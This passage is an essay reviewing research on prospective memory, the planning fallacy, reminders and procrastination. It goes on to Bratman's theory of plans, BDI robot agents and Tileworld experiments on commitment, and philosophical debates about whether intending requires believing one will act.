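When the experimenters asked afterwards, everyone knew what a red screen meant, so those who missed it had remembered the instruction but failed to act on it at the right moment. Einstein and colleagues think people keep an intention alive by bringing it back to mind every so often, which takes attention. That would explain why interruptions did more harm to people who had attention to spare. It also fits the second experiment, in which people answered 62% of the questions in one task correctly when they had nothing to remember and 55% when they did.

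Rose, Doolen and O'Rear (2023), in *They Forgot Their "Baby"?!*, tested memory with something people care about more than a key press. They wanted to understand how parents can leave a sleeping baby in a car, and at colleagues' suggestion they used phones as the closest thing students have to a baby. They took the phones of 192 students who had come to the laboratory for another experiment, and gave each student an activity tracker to clip to the back of their clothes. At the end, an observer secretly watched whether the students asked for their phones and returned the trackers before they left.

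About 7% of the students forgot the phone and 18% forgot the tracker. Among students whom the experimenters had explicitly told to remember both, almost 5% forgot the phone and 18% forgot the tracker. The wait ranged from about five minutes to over three hours, and its length mostly didn't affect forgetting either. Most students said the phone had simply "popped into mind".

This is weak evidence that telling people to remember doesn't help. Rose and colleagues tested one group after the other instead of assigning students at random, and the students given the explicit instruction had to wait more than twice as long on average. Only about a dozen students across both groups forgot their phones, so even if the instruction had halved the rate of forgetting, the effect could easily have gone undetected.

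Unlike those two experiments, the economist Keith Ericson's *Forgetting We Forget* (2011) measured how well people expected to remember. Ericson gave students a choice between a small payment that would arrive automatically and a larger one that they would have to remember to claim six months later. If a student prefers a claimable $20 to an automatic $15, then unless she enjoys gambling, she must think she has at least a 75% chance of claiming it, since 0.75 × 20 = 15. If she dislikes risk or finds claiming a nuisance, she must think her chance is even higher. An advantage of this method is that overconfidence costs the students money. According to Ericson's *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (2014), the students' choices implied that they thought they had at least a 75% chance of claiming, but only about half of them did.

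Tasoff and Letzler (2014), in *Everyone believes in redemption*, found that people expected to send in a rebate form about 80% of the time but did so about 30% of the time.

In laboratory tasks, people sometimes underrate their memory. When they predict whether they will remember to do an everyday task, they may be judging how much they want to do it instead of how likely it is to come to mind. *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) reports a similar pattern in predictions about reminiscing. People overestimate how much they will think back on their experiences, and how much they want to do so predicts their forecasts better than it predicts what they later report. The students who planned their time around large payoffs made a similar mistake.

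### How long things take

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). It refers to people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Kahneman later gave the example of a team he had worked with to write a school textbook on decision-making. The members all estimated that they would finish in about two years, but the book took eight. After they had made their estimates, Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on such projects, how other teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this but had still given an estimate like everyone else's.

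Kahneman and Tversky argued that people underestimate how long a project will take because they add up the time they expect each step to need, instead of looking at how long similar projects took. People tend to leave out mishaps because each one is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. If a project has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious delay, the chance of at least one such delay is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

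The best-known test of how well people predict their own speed is in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross. They asked 37 psychology students when they expected to finish their final-year theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. They had also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 49 days, which was still less than the average time the students took.

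In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while making predictions. They talked mostly about how they would do the work and seldom about how long similar work had taken before. When people predicted how long someone else would take, they relied more on past experience but overestimated the time.

A student may finish late because her computer broke down, or because she spent half the mornings she had set aside for writing on something else. Only the second is a plan-action gap, and the completion date alone doesn't show which happened.

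Later researchers have disputed how general the bias is and what causes it. In their 2012 review, *From Origami to Software Development*, Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen found that people tend to underestimate how long large tasks will take but often overestimate small ones. People would make both errors if they were unsure and guessed something close to a typical duration, much as Gabaix and Laibson's agents fall back on what is usual. Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued in 2005 that people may consult the past after all, but remember tasks as having taken less time than they did. Something similar seems to happen with exercise. In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control* (2023), Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky report that the more people overestimate their past gym visits, the more they overestimate their future ones.

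The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people ignore their past, making them think about it should help, but if they misremember it, they need written records. In one experiment, Buehler and his co-authors eliminated the bias by having students recall how earlier assignments had gone and then describe how the present one could go the same way. That favours the first explanation, at least for students with recent assignments to remember.

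### If-then plans and reminders

Predicting their own behavior more accurately doesn't by itself make people follow through. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed implementation intentions as a way to make people more likely to act. Instead of "I will take my vitamins", a person resolves, "At the breakfast table each morning, I will take my vitamins." The idea is that the table then brings the vitamins to mind automatically, so she doesn't have to keep thinking about them.

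Paschal Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer pooled 642 tests of such plans in *The When and How of Planning* (2024). The average benefit ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. This means that the average person with a plan does better than about 61% to 75% of people without one. The benefit was larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when people were highly motivated, and when they rehearsed the plan.

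Einstein and colleagues found no benefit from if-then plans. In their third experiment, 48 students did the computer tasks while holding six digits in memory. Half of them had 6 seconds at each red screen to imagine the task changing and themselves pressing the key. They remembered to press it 81% of the time, and the others 85%. The experiment had only a 39% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so this hardly contradicts the 642 tests. But the plans may really have made no difference. In an earlier experiment where such a plan did help, people had 45 seconds to form it. The end of a task is also a much vaguer cue than a breakfast table. And an if-then plan is supposed to spare people the effort of keeping an intention in mind, yet having something to remember reduced the number of correct answers by the same amount in both groups.

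In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), Mariana Carrera and four other economists report a larger experiment, with 877 gym members. They asked some members to choose the days and times at which they would exercise over the next two weeks, and the others to write down when they had exercised over the past two. Planning didn't increase attendance, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small benefits. Carrera and her co-authors contrast this with one-off actions such as getting vaccinated, where asking people when and where they will act has worked. A plan to exercise may fail for reasons that have little to do with forgetting, since a member who remembers the plan may still not feel like going.

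For people who forget, an external reminder seems more reliable than a mental trick. Einstein and colleagues report that in a follow-up experiment, a small blue dot in the corner of the screen eliminated the harm from interruptions. UT Arlington's *Reminders can eliminate age-related decline in memory* (2024) describes a laboratory study in which reminders made up for the decline in older adults' prospective memory. Ericson cites an experiment outside the laboratory in which randomly assigned reminders increased savings.

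PsyPost's *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* reports Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm's finding that people who rely on reminders learn less well what they are supposed to do. This would matter mainly if the reminder later failed or was unavailable.

A more common problem is that people who need a reminder don't set one. According to *The Functions and Dysfunctions of Reminders*, a doctoral thesis on consumers, shoppers overestimate how well they will remember what to buy and often shop without a list when they need one. This may be why simple reminders from a bank or clinic can have a noticeable effect, even though almost everyone has a calendar on their phone.

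### Forgetting and not wanting to

A form that someone never sends may have slipped her mind, or she may have remembered it every day and put it off. From outside the two look the same. In the simplest model, the chance that she sends the form is

$$P(\text{acts}) = P(\text{remembers}) \times P(\text{is willing} \mid \text{remembers}).$$

If 48 out of 100 people send in a form, the other 52 may have forgotten it or been unwilling to send it. Researchers can use a well-timed reminder to distinguish forgetting from unwillingness. Suppose they choose another 100 people at random and remind them just when they can act, and 80 send the form. If the reminder only jogs their memory, then 80% of people are willing to send the form when they remember it, and only 60% remember it without a reminder, since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

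A reminder may nag people into acting as well as remind them. Varying the reward too helps check for this, because someone who has completely forgotten a rebate form cannot respond to a larger rebate. Two experiments in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (Taubinsky, 2014) vary reminders and rewards together for this reason, to test a model of inattention. The check is imperfect, since people who know that more is at stake may try harder to remember.

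Another option is to make remembering harder without changing the reward, as Einstein and colleagues did with the stream of digits. They assigned people to the two groups at random, and pressing the key was equally easy in both. They also told everyone that all the tasks mattered equally, which makes it less likely that the busier group cared less about the key. The drop from 92% to 76% is therefore good evidence of a cognitive limit. Avoyan and colleagues' result also looks cognitive. The students could earn the same amounts throughout and had little reason to want a different split later, but they saw much more of the games when playing than when planning.

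Evidence from rebate forms suggests that forgetting is not the main problem, because a reminder did little to close the 49-point gap between expected and actual redemption. Tasoff and Letzler tried three ways of reducing this gap. Telling people how few of an earlier group had sent the form reduced it by 7 points, and reminding them of the deadline reduced it by 8. In an earlier version of the paper, Letzler and Tasoff concluded that neither had any effect, presumably because differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance. Making the form easier to send halved the gap.

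The timing of a reminder matters, though, because forgetting and procrastination can make each other worse, as Ericson's 2014 paper shows. Suppose the present-biased woman with the tax form, who gives half weight to everything after today, has ten days left. The form now takes only 4 units of effort and brings the same refund of 10 the day after she does it. Doing it today is worth $-4 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 1$. Doing it tomorrow is worth $\tfrac12 \times (10 - 4) = 3$, multiplied by the chance that she remembers. She is a naive planner who thinks this chance is 99%, so she puts the form off, almost certain that she will do it tomorrow.

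She puts off the form every day until the deadline, when she would do it. But suppose she actually has only a 90% chance of remembering the form from one day to the next, and once she forgets it, she never remembers it again. Her chance of still remembering it on the last day is then $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

Present bias or an imperfect memory alone would have done no harm here. With a perfect memory, she would have completed the form at the deadline, and without present bias, she would have completed it at once. If she gets a reminder on the third day, she puts the form off again and has a 48% chance of completing it. If the reminder comes on the last day, she is certain to complete it. So a reminder that has little effect may have come too early.

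Ericson points out that better memory can do harm. If the same woman thought her chance of remembering tomorrow was below one third, she would fill in the form today, but she would wait if someone promised her a reminder.

An economist who ignored forgetting would also overestimate her impatience. If he saw that the form was undone and assumed she had remembered it, he would conclude that she gives the future a weight below 0.4, because with a higher weight she would have done it on the last day. Her true weight is 0.5. In the 2017 version of the paper, Ericson shows with a calculation that assuming perfect memory biases estimates of present bias.

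People may also have a motive for making bad forecasts. It is pleasant to believe that a tedious job will be short, and someone who believes it has less reason to start early. *Motivated Procrastination*, a working paper, tested this over four weeks with a tedious task whose length people didn't know. Those who had more room to believe what they liked were more optimistic about the work and put more of it off. A cognitive limit can also make people misjudge a task, but this mistake came from what they wanted to be true. More information might not correct it, partly because they remembered selectively what they had already learned.

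## When a limited agent should stick to its plan

A driver who keeps comparing two nearly equal routes often changes her plan and gains nothing, so she should choose once and keep to that route. But if she hears that a lorry has blocked it, she should think again. The cases in between are harder. If she hears that traffic on the other road is lighter than usual, she can't tell whether the news is worth thinking about without thinking about it a little.

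Michael Bratman developed a theory of planning for limited agents in his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He then helped two computer scientists turn the theory into a design for a robot. That design led to experiments on how firmly an agent should stick to its plans.

### What plans do for a limited agent

Philosophers had often explained intentions as combinations of desires and beliefs. On this view, a man who raises his arm to hail a cab wants to signal and believes that raising his arm will do it. Bratman started with intentions about the future and asked why people form them when they could wait and decide at the time. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, which is often short at the moment of action, so it helps to have decided earlier. Deciding earlier also helps people coordinate their actions with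 other people and with their own other activities.

His example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Having settled on that, he doesn't consider staying another week. The intention leaves open how he will get to the airport, which gives him a definite problem to solve. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he compares them for speed, convenience and cost.

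In Bratman's account, an agent's plans must be consistent with one another and with what the agent believes, and the agent must fill in any missing steps by the time it needs them. Until then, it helps to leave them out. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book afterwards, as long as she hasn't also decided to pay for the book in cash. Since nobody can foresee much of the distant future, detailed plans for it are often wasted effort.

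A plan saves thought and helps others coordinate with the agent only if the agent mostly leaves it alone. If Bratman asked himself every hour whether to fly on Sunday, the plan would save him no thought, and his wife could not rely on it when she arranged to meet him. So by default he does not reconsider. An agent can therefore reasonably carry out a plan that it would also have reasonably dropped if it had reconsidered.

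Bratman treats intention as a state of mind in its own right. Boella (2002) tries to do without this extra state in *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*. His agent starts with several rough plans and estimates a range of values for each. If one plan is worth at most 3 and another at least 4, it discards the first. It then works out the remaining plans in more detail until the loss from further delay would outweigh the likely gain from more detail. The best plan at that point becomes its intention, and the agent sticks to it because looking for another would not be worth the time.

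This explains commitment when thinking takes a lot of effort. It fits Bratman's second reason less well, because breaking a lunch date can let a friend down even if reconsidering it took no effort. Boella could count the friend's disappointment against a new plan, but then the effort of planning would no longer explain the commitment by itself.

### A robot that filters its options

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes the part of an artificial agent that decides what to do. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted and a library of recipes for getting things done. Computer scientists call this a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and has to fix a terminal with a faulty display.

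The design has five working parts:

1. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in a partial plan. Rosie believes that picture tubes often burn out, so it settles on replacing the tube and takes a new one along. This reasoning can happen at any time until a missing step is about to make the plan fail, and then it must happen.
2. The opportunity analyser proposes options when the agent notices a change around it. These may have nothing to do with any current plan. Some are chances to get something the agent wants, and others are ways to avoid a threat.
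3. The compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
4. The override mechanism examines the same options at the same time, looking for problems or opportunities important enough to disturb a plan. If an incompatible option passes this test, it goes on to deliberation together with the intended action it would replace. If not, the agent ignores it.
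5. Deliberation weighs the options that reach it and adds the winner to the agent's plans. It may also confirm the old plan.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save no effort. For example, it could check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. Such a simple filter will make mistakes, and Bratman and colleagues accept that it may be "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

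They say less about the override mechanism, though the design depends on it most. They describe what it should achieve but not which conditions should trigger it. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani sets out to formulate these principles for when an agent ought to undo an intention it has committed to.

### When caution pays

In the paper's terms, an agent is cautious if an option incompatible with its plan makes it reconsider the plan, and bold if it carries on anyway. Six versions of the repair job show how caution and boldness can turn out. In all six, Rosie arrives with a new tube and has other jobs waiting.

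| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | How it turns out |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast control is off | Reconsiders and turns up the contrast | Caution pays, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | Caution fails, because the small gain isn't worth the long comparison |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Caution fails, because nothing changes |
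| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Boldness pays |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | Boldness fails |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Boldness pays |

In the last case Rosie fits the worse tube, though it would have chosen the better one if it had stopped to compare them. Bratman and colleagues see no fault in this, because the benefit of the better tube would not have made up for the effort of comparing.

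Rosie can't know beforehand which of these cases it is in, so it needs a rule that does well on average. One such rule, from Russell and Wefald's value of computation, is to reconsider when the expected gain outweighs the time spent thinking. Suppose reconsidering takes 5 minutes and finds a better option one time in four. If the better option saves 30 minutes, Rosie should reconsider, and will gain $\tfrac14 \times 30 - 5 = 2.5$ minutes on average, even though it wastes 5 minutes three times out of four. If the better option saves only 10 minutes, Rosie should carry on with its plan, even though it will miss a net saving of 5 minutes one time in four.

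A designer can make the override more or less sensitive, but reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. The paper also argues against hoping for a perfect override. If an agent deliberated only when that would lead to a worthwhile change, its designer could simply have it take the new option at once, since the trigger would already have identified the change as worthwhile. But an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed chances.

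### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated world for testing these ideas. An agent on a grid has to move tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear while it works, at a rate the experimenter sets. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare bold and cautious agents, and the results supported commitment.

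The early Tileworld gave an agent little to think about, because the agent's only goal was to fill holes and a given hole earned the same score however it was filled. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack considered this a weakness, since the experiments were meant to show what an agent loses by thinking less. She gave the agent a fuel tank to keep filled and stockpiles of tiles to build, and awarded extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Carrying more tiles at once used fuel faster.

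She then tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, and the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed. She ran 51 trials of each combination, each long enough for an agent to move 80,000 squares.

The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at nine of the 11 rates, though not enormous. It was small in a slow world, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank. In a slow world few new options come up, and the agent usually has time to consider them. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by thinking about every option. In a very fast world it completes few of its tasks, so each chance it misses matters more. At the highest rate of change both agents scored very poorly, which left little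 room for a difference.

In these experiments the designer chose how committed the agent would be. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide as it went along. Their world was a simpler one, a grid of 20 by 20 squares where the agent scored by reaching holes. A bold agent never replanned while carrying out a plan, and a cautious one replanned before every move. The third, adaptive agent kept going only if

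$$\text{distance to its hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated}}.$$

For example, if the average distance is 10 and the agent estimates that two new holes have appeared, the right-hand side is 5. The agent carries on if its hole is three steps away, but reconsiders if it is eight steps away. One of the new holes is more likely to be closer when more of them have appeared.

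Schut and Wooldridge varied the world's rate of change relative to the agent from 1 to 80, and set planning time to 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a rate of change of about 28; above that, the cautious one did better. The adaptive agent did better than both at every rate.

It's odd that the bold agent won at all when planning took no time, since the cautious agent could replan without delay. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the intuition that sticking with a plan is better when the world is unlikely to change much.

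When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's score suffered most because it had to plan again after every move. The adaptive agent now scored about the same as the bold one. Schut and Wooldridge count the adaptive agent's far fewer moves as an advantage, but making fewer moves helps only if moves are penalised, and their scoring did not penalise them.

The adaptive agent's rule is also rather rough. For an agent in the middle of the grid, the nearest of four randomly scattered holes is on average about 60% as far away as a single hole would be, not a quarter as far, as the formula implies. The rule also has no term for the time planning takes, although the theory behind it does. The agent reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, but an agent that counted planning time would also have had a reason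 to reconsider less often. They also told the agent beforehand how often holes appear, which an agent in an unfamiliar world would have to learn.

Pollack's committed agents never did worse on average than the uncommitted ones, while Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent fell behind in fast-changing worlds when planning took no time. The two studies used worlds that differ too much for their rates of change to be compared directly. But the results make it unlikely that one degree of commitment suits every agent. The right degree depends on how fast things change, how long planning takes, and how much better a new plan is likely to be.

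### People who repeat their last choice

People may save thought by relying on past decisions, even when all the information they need is in front of them. Khaw and Zorrilla (2018), in *Deeper Habits*, tested this with 24 people who played an investment game. In each round the computer offered a player one property, which she could buy or pass up. Every property cost \$1,000,000 of play money and paid a single "rent", which varied widely between properties. Only the rents counted towards her real earnings.

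A player started with \$11,000,000 and had a 10% chance of receiving another \$4,000,000 each round. In the long run, this was enough to buy four properties every ten rounds, so she had to be selective. The game had a 0.2% chance of ending after each round, which made any leftover money worthless. The best strategy is to buy whenever the rent is above a threshold that falls as the player gets richer. Both the rent and her money were on the screen, and her last choice had no bearing on what she should do next.

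Yet at a given level of wealth, the players' odds of buying were about 50% higher if they had just bought. Khaw and Zorrilla had removed the usual reasons for repeating a choice. The players had no time limit, and the cursor returned to a point midway between the two buttons before each round, so switching took no extra effort. Across all 27,638 choices, the average effect was very unlikely to be due to chance, though it was statistically significant in only eight of the 24 players individually.

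Khaw and Zorrilla's explanation resembles Bratman's default. A player glances at the screen and either repeats her last choice or thinks the problem through, and she is more likely to think when more is at stake. They fitted a model of this kind to the data and estimated that players thought the problem through at least 73% of the time in every situation. Players earned \$12.63 on average, compared with \$13.32 for the best strategy. The model's estimates attribute 13 cents of this 69-cent shortfall, or about 1% of earnings, to repeating choices and the other 56 cents to imprecise thinking.

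This is weaker evidence for a separate decision about whether to think. A player might think afresh in every round but be free-spending for a while and then stingy. Her purchases would come in runs, as if she had been repeating her previous choice. Khaw and Zorrilla allowed for lasting differences between players and for gradual trends over a game, but not for swings like these. Players also took about 80 milliseconds longer when they switched, which fits the idea that switching requires thought, but people are often slightly quicker at repeating a response in any case.

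The players also did not state any plans. The experiment shows that people rely on what they did last, but they may not rely in the same way on what they intend to do next week.

### The charge of plan worship

If an agent sticks to its plans only because doing so usually gives better results, it is hard to see why it should stick to one when it can tell that this time the results will be worse. This objection comes from moral philosophy, where J. J. C. Smart raised it against rule utilitarians, who hold that people should follow the rules that have the best consequences overall. His example was a promise made to a dying man on a desert island, in a case where breaking it would do more good. Smart said that someone who keeps the promise because promise-keeping generally does good is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship".

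One way to avoid the charge is to give plans no authority of their own. Donald Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report", a judgement based on what the agent knows so far. When the agent learns something relevant, it has no general reason to stand by the old judgement. Bratman thinks this view leaves out the drawbacks of reopening a plan. Other plans may depend on it, and the agent can't do anything else while it works out the consequences.

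In his 1992 paper he sorts new information by how it affects a plan. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre. If she learns that it has burned down, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend what she believes to be impossible. If she reads another good review, she has no reason to reconsider. But she might learn that the tickets cost more than she expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. In such cases, habit usually determines whether people reconsider, rather than deliberation about whether to deliberate.

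Bratman judges these habits by their long-run results. If a habit does well enough, an agent can reasonably follow it and leave a plan alone, and if the plan was reasonable to begin with, carrying it out is reasonable too. The results include more than saved time. Someone known for keeping lunch dates will find it easier to make them, and someone who knows she doesn't abandon projects lightly has more reason to put up with the hard early months of writing a book.

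Bratman judges habits by their results and single decisions by the habits, so his account seems open to Smart's objection. He answers by limiting its scope. If it is obvious to the woman that changing her plan would be worth the trouble, she has to reconsider, just as she would if the theatre had burned down. She should rely on her habits only when this isn't obvious.

The answer avoids plan worship by agreeing with the objector about the obvious cases. Bratman still has an argument against Davidson, since most new information doesn't make the right response obvious. But if results justify a habit, it is unclear why the limit should hold when a more stubborn habit would have better results, and Bratman admits that such habits may exist. Edward McClennen used this point to defend resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because being the kind of agent that does so brings better results.

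Bratman also makes an exception for people who have special reason to distrust their own judgement. Someone on a diet, for example, may find it obvious late at night that eating cake is worth it. The exception seems right, but she has to decide whether it applies to her using the same judgement that is in doubt.

Bratman conjectured that the standard for designing efficient systems differs from the standard for reflective agents. A designer can build in whatever rules for reconsidering work best in the long run, including rules with no exception for obvious cases. The designer judges the rules and the machine follows them, but a reflective person has to do both. If she followed such a rule in an obvious case, she would be telling herself to ignore an overwhelming reason because of a rule she accepts only for its results.

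This argument applies to any agent that reflects, human or not. A machine that asked for reasons for both its rules and its actions would be in the same position as the woman at the theatre. The designer can face Smart's question too, if she is watching when the machine follows its rule into an obvious mistake and she can easily stop it.

Bratman later decided that the reduced need for deliberation did not fully answer the objection. According to Millgram's review of Bratman's 2018 essay collection, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman adds that people care about governing their own lives and do so partly by planning. That would give someone a further reason to keep to a plan, even when the plan looks second best.

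Millgram doubts that people care about governing themselves as much as this explanation requires. Many dream of being swept away by passion, take jobs that leave them at an employer's mercy, or rearrange their day by phone from one minute to the next. He also gives the example of a battalion commander acting on orders. A commander who plans badly is irrational in the same way as anyone else who plans badly, so the explanation should presumably be the same. But the commander isn't governing himself when he carries out the orders.

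### Judging policies instead of acts

A more radical reply is that the objection applies the wrong test. Bounded optimality already judges whole programs instead of single decisions. A short 2025 essay, *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, further argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a single action is boundedly rational. The Bellman equation is the general form of the house seller's backward calculation, which builds the best plan out of the best actions, but a limited agent may be unable to run any algorithm that produces the best action every time.

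The essay's example uses SHA-3, a standard scrambling function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The author scrambles a random string of 512 bits and asks how many times the letter "e" occurs in the original, written in the usual notation of digits and letters. The right answer for that string is 10. But there are far too many possible strings for a program to store the answers, so a program that always guesses the average is probably close to the best available. (The essay gives the average as 32, by dividing 512 by 16. But 512 bits make only 128 characters, so the average is 8.)

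A commenter objected that different strings can give the same scrambled result, so there may be no single original to ask about. The author agreed and suggested using a function that never gives two strings the same result, which fixes the example. Guessing 8 is the worse answer here, but the better program still gives it, much as Rosie was right to carry on with the worse tube.

Single actions can still be judged in some cases. If two programs use the same computing resources and differ only in their answer to one question, the one with the better answer is the better program, and in that sense the other gets the question wrong. This criticism doesn't apply to guessing 8, because a program that also handled this particular string correctly would need extra storage for a case that would almost never come up.

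The value of a policy also depends on the range of cases used to judge it. Carrying on regardless may be Rosie's best policy for office terminals in general but a bad one for a museum's collection of old machines. If the range contains only one case, judging the policy is the same as judging the act. The argument doesn't establish how wide the range should be.

It also does not fully answer Smart, because it defends an agent that did not stop to think, whereas the plan worshipper already knows that another option is better and ignores it. Someone who has seen the original string and counted ten "e"s would be foolish to guess 8. Using a better answer that is already at hand takes very little effort, so the best policy will nearly always include doing so. The exceptions are when other people respond to the policy itself. A friend who knows that you cancel lunch whenever something slightly better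 turns up will ask you less often, even if each cancellation was worthwhile on its own.

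## Whether a plan is a reason to expect the action

A friend who knows how often you cancel lunch can estimate how likely you are to turn up on Friday. You know the same record, and you also know that you have decided to go. It isn't obvious how much that decision should change your estimate.

Suppose a woman plans in the morning to stop at the bookshop while cycling home, but her mind wanders on the ride and she often goes past it. Last year she stopped on 30 of the 100 evenings when she had planned to, and on 2 of the 100 when she had not. She was fifteen times as likely to stop when she had planned to, so her plan is good evidence that she will. But she should still expect not to stop, because she did so on fewer than half of the evenings when she had planned to.

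Michael Bratman used the example of a forgetful cyclist in his 1987 book to argue that people can intend to do something without believing they will do it.

### Intending without believing

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, counts Paul Grice, Gilbert Harman and David Velleman among the philosophers who hold that intending to do something consists in believing that one will do it, or at least involves that belief. This view would explain why it sounds odd to say "I'm going to stop at the bookshop, and I probably won't." It would also explain why people can base further plans on their intentions. Someone who plans to buy a book today and invites a friend to see it tonight is counting on having it.

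On this view, the cyclist does not intend to stop, because she knows her record and doesn't believe she will. She may intend something weaker, such as trying to stop. Yet she behaves like someone with an ordinary intention. She has put a note of the book's title in her pocket and turned down a drink at the other end of town. If she remembers the shop, she will stop without making another decision.

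Velleman identifies an intention with a belief that makes itself true. A person forms it by considering what she prefers, and once she has it, the belief is itself evidence that she will act. The cyclist's belief wouldn't work like this, since she isn't thinking about it when she reaches the shop. Velleman also writes that nobody is entitled to intend something without reason to believe that the intention will lead to the action, which seems to rule out her plan. (He elsewhere explains how someone could intend to learn Chinese, so Marušić is unsure how strictly he means this.)

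In Bratman's view, the cyclist intends to stop and has no settled belief about whether she will. But he also requires plans to be consistent with beliefs, and a 30% chance of stopping comes close to breaking that rule. Marušić argues that even if people can rationally intend to do something without believing they will do it, they can't rationally intend it outright while believing they will probably fail. Bratman's view better fits a cyclist who stops about half the time.

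Richard Holton, who also separates intention from belief, calls an intention partial if the agent has at least one other intention aimed at the same end. If the cyclist plans to stop at the shop, and also plans to order the book online if she gets home without it, both intentions are partial. This describes a sensible cyclist well, but it also implies that if she has no back-up, her intention is complete however much she doubts that she will stop. Marušić finds this implausible, since an unfinished thing is partial even though its other parts don't exist.

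None of these views changes the cyclist's chance of stopping, and they disagree partly about which states to call "intentions". Whether she believes she will stop still matters in practice. Her plan can save her from weighing other errands even if she doubts that she will carry it out, but it isn't enough to support inviting her friend, because for that she also needs to expect to have the book.

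### Resolutions that usually fail

Marušić is mainly interested in people who remember what they decided but find it hard to do. A woman decides to quit smoking, throws away her cigarettes and moves her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But she has read in a medical journal that ex-smokers often needed eight to ten attempts, and she has no reason to think that she is different. If they needed nine on average, one in nine of their attempts succeeded, and the rate would be lower if it included people who never managed to quit.

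Four claims about her are each plausible, but they can't all be true:

- Her evidence makes it likely that she will smoke again.
- Nobody should believe something that the evidence makes likely to be false.
- A decision is serious only if the person believes that she will carry it out.
- She can reasonably make a serious decision to quit.

Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that people usually know what they are going to do by deciding, without observing themselves. Someone wondering whether to go to the park this afternoon doesn't reason that it is Wednesday and she always goes on Wednesdays. Even if the smoker's decision gives her this kind of knowledge, Marušić thinks the statistics can undermine it. A mathematician may know the result of a long calculation without any evidence about her own skill, but she loses that knowledge if an equally good colleague gets a different result. The statistics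 should undermine the smoker's confidence in the same way.

Someone who thinks belief must follow the track record could instead say that the smoker's decision is unreasonable, and that she should not decide to quit until she has better grounds for expecting to succeed. Marušić objects that this would forbid many of the decisions people care about most, such as saving for a house or promising to look after their parents. The view is also little help to someone who has already decided. Keeping to a decision may be best even if making it was a mistake, just as a person who should not have walked into a minefield may do best to stay where she is.

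A better defence of the track record denies that a serious decision requires belief. The smoker could intend to quit, give herself a one-in-nine chance, and act accordingly. Marušić replies that she can't rationally act as if she will quit and also as if she probably won't. He thinks someone who expects to fail ought to hedge, even if moving to the non-smoking section improves her chances. But she can hedge and still be serious. She can change the reservation because it helps and also save a helpline's number because she will probably need it. Someone on her ninth attempt who arranges support for the third week is arguably more serious than someone who feels certain and arranges nothing.

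She could also decide only to try to quit. Marušić answers with a dilemma, which *Promising to Try* (2015) discusses for promises. If trying means not smoking even when she badly wants to, it is as hard as quitting. If it allows her to smoke at those times, her decision is worth very little. But there seems to be a middle option. She could decide to wait twenty minutes and phone her sister before each cigarette, which is easier than quitting and much better than nothing.

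Marušić's own solution is to reject the rule that nobody should believe against the evidence. The smoker can settle whether she will smoke again either by predicting from the statistics or by deciding on the strength of her reasons for quitting. He argues that if the matter is up to her, she should decide it and then believe that she will do what she has decided. On his view, her doctor should still expect her to fail, even though they have the same evidence.

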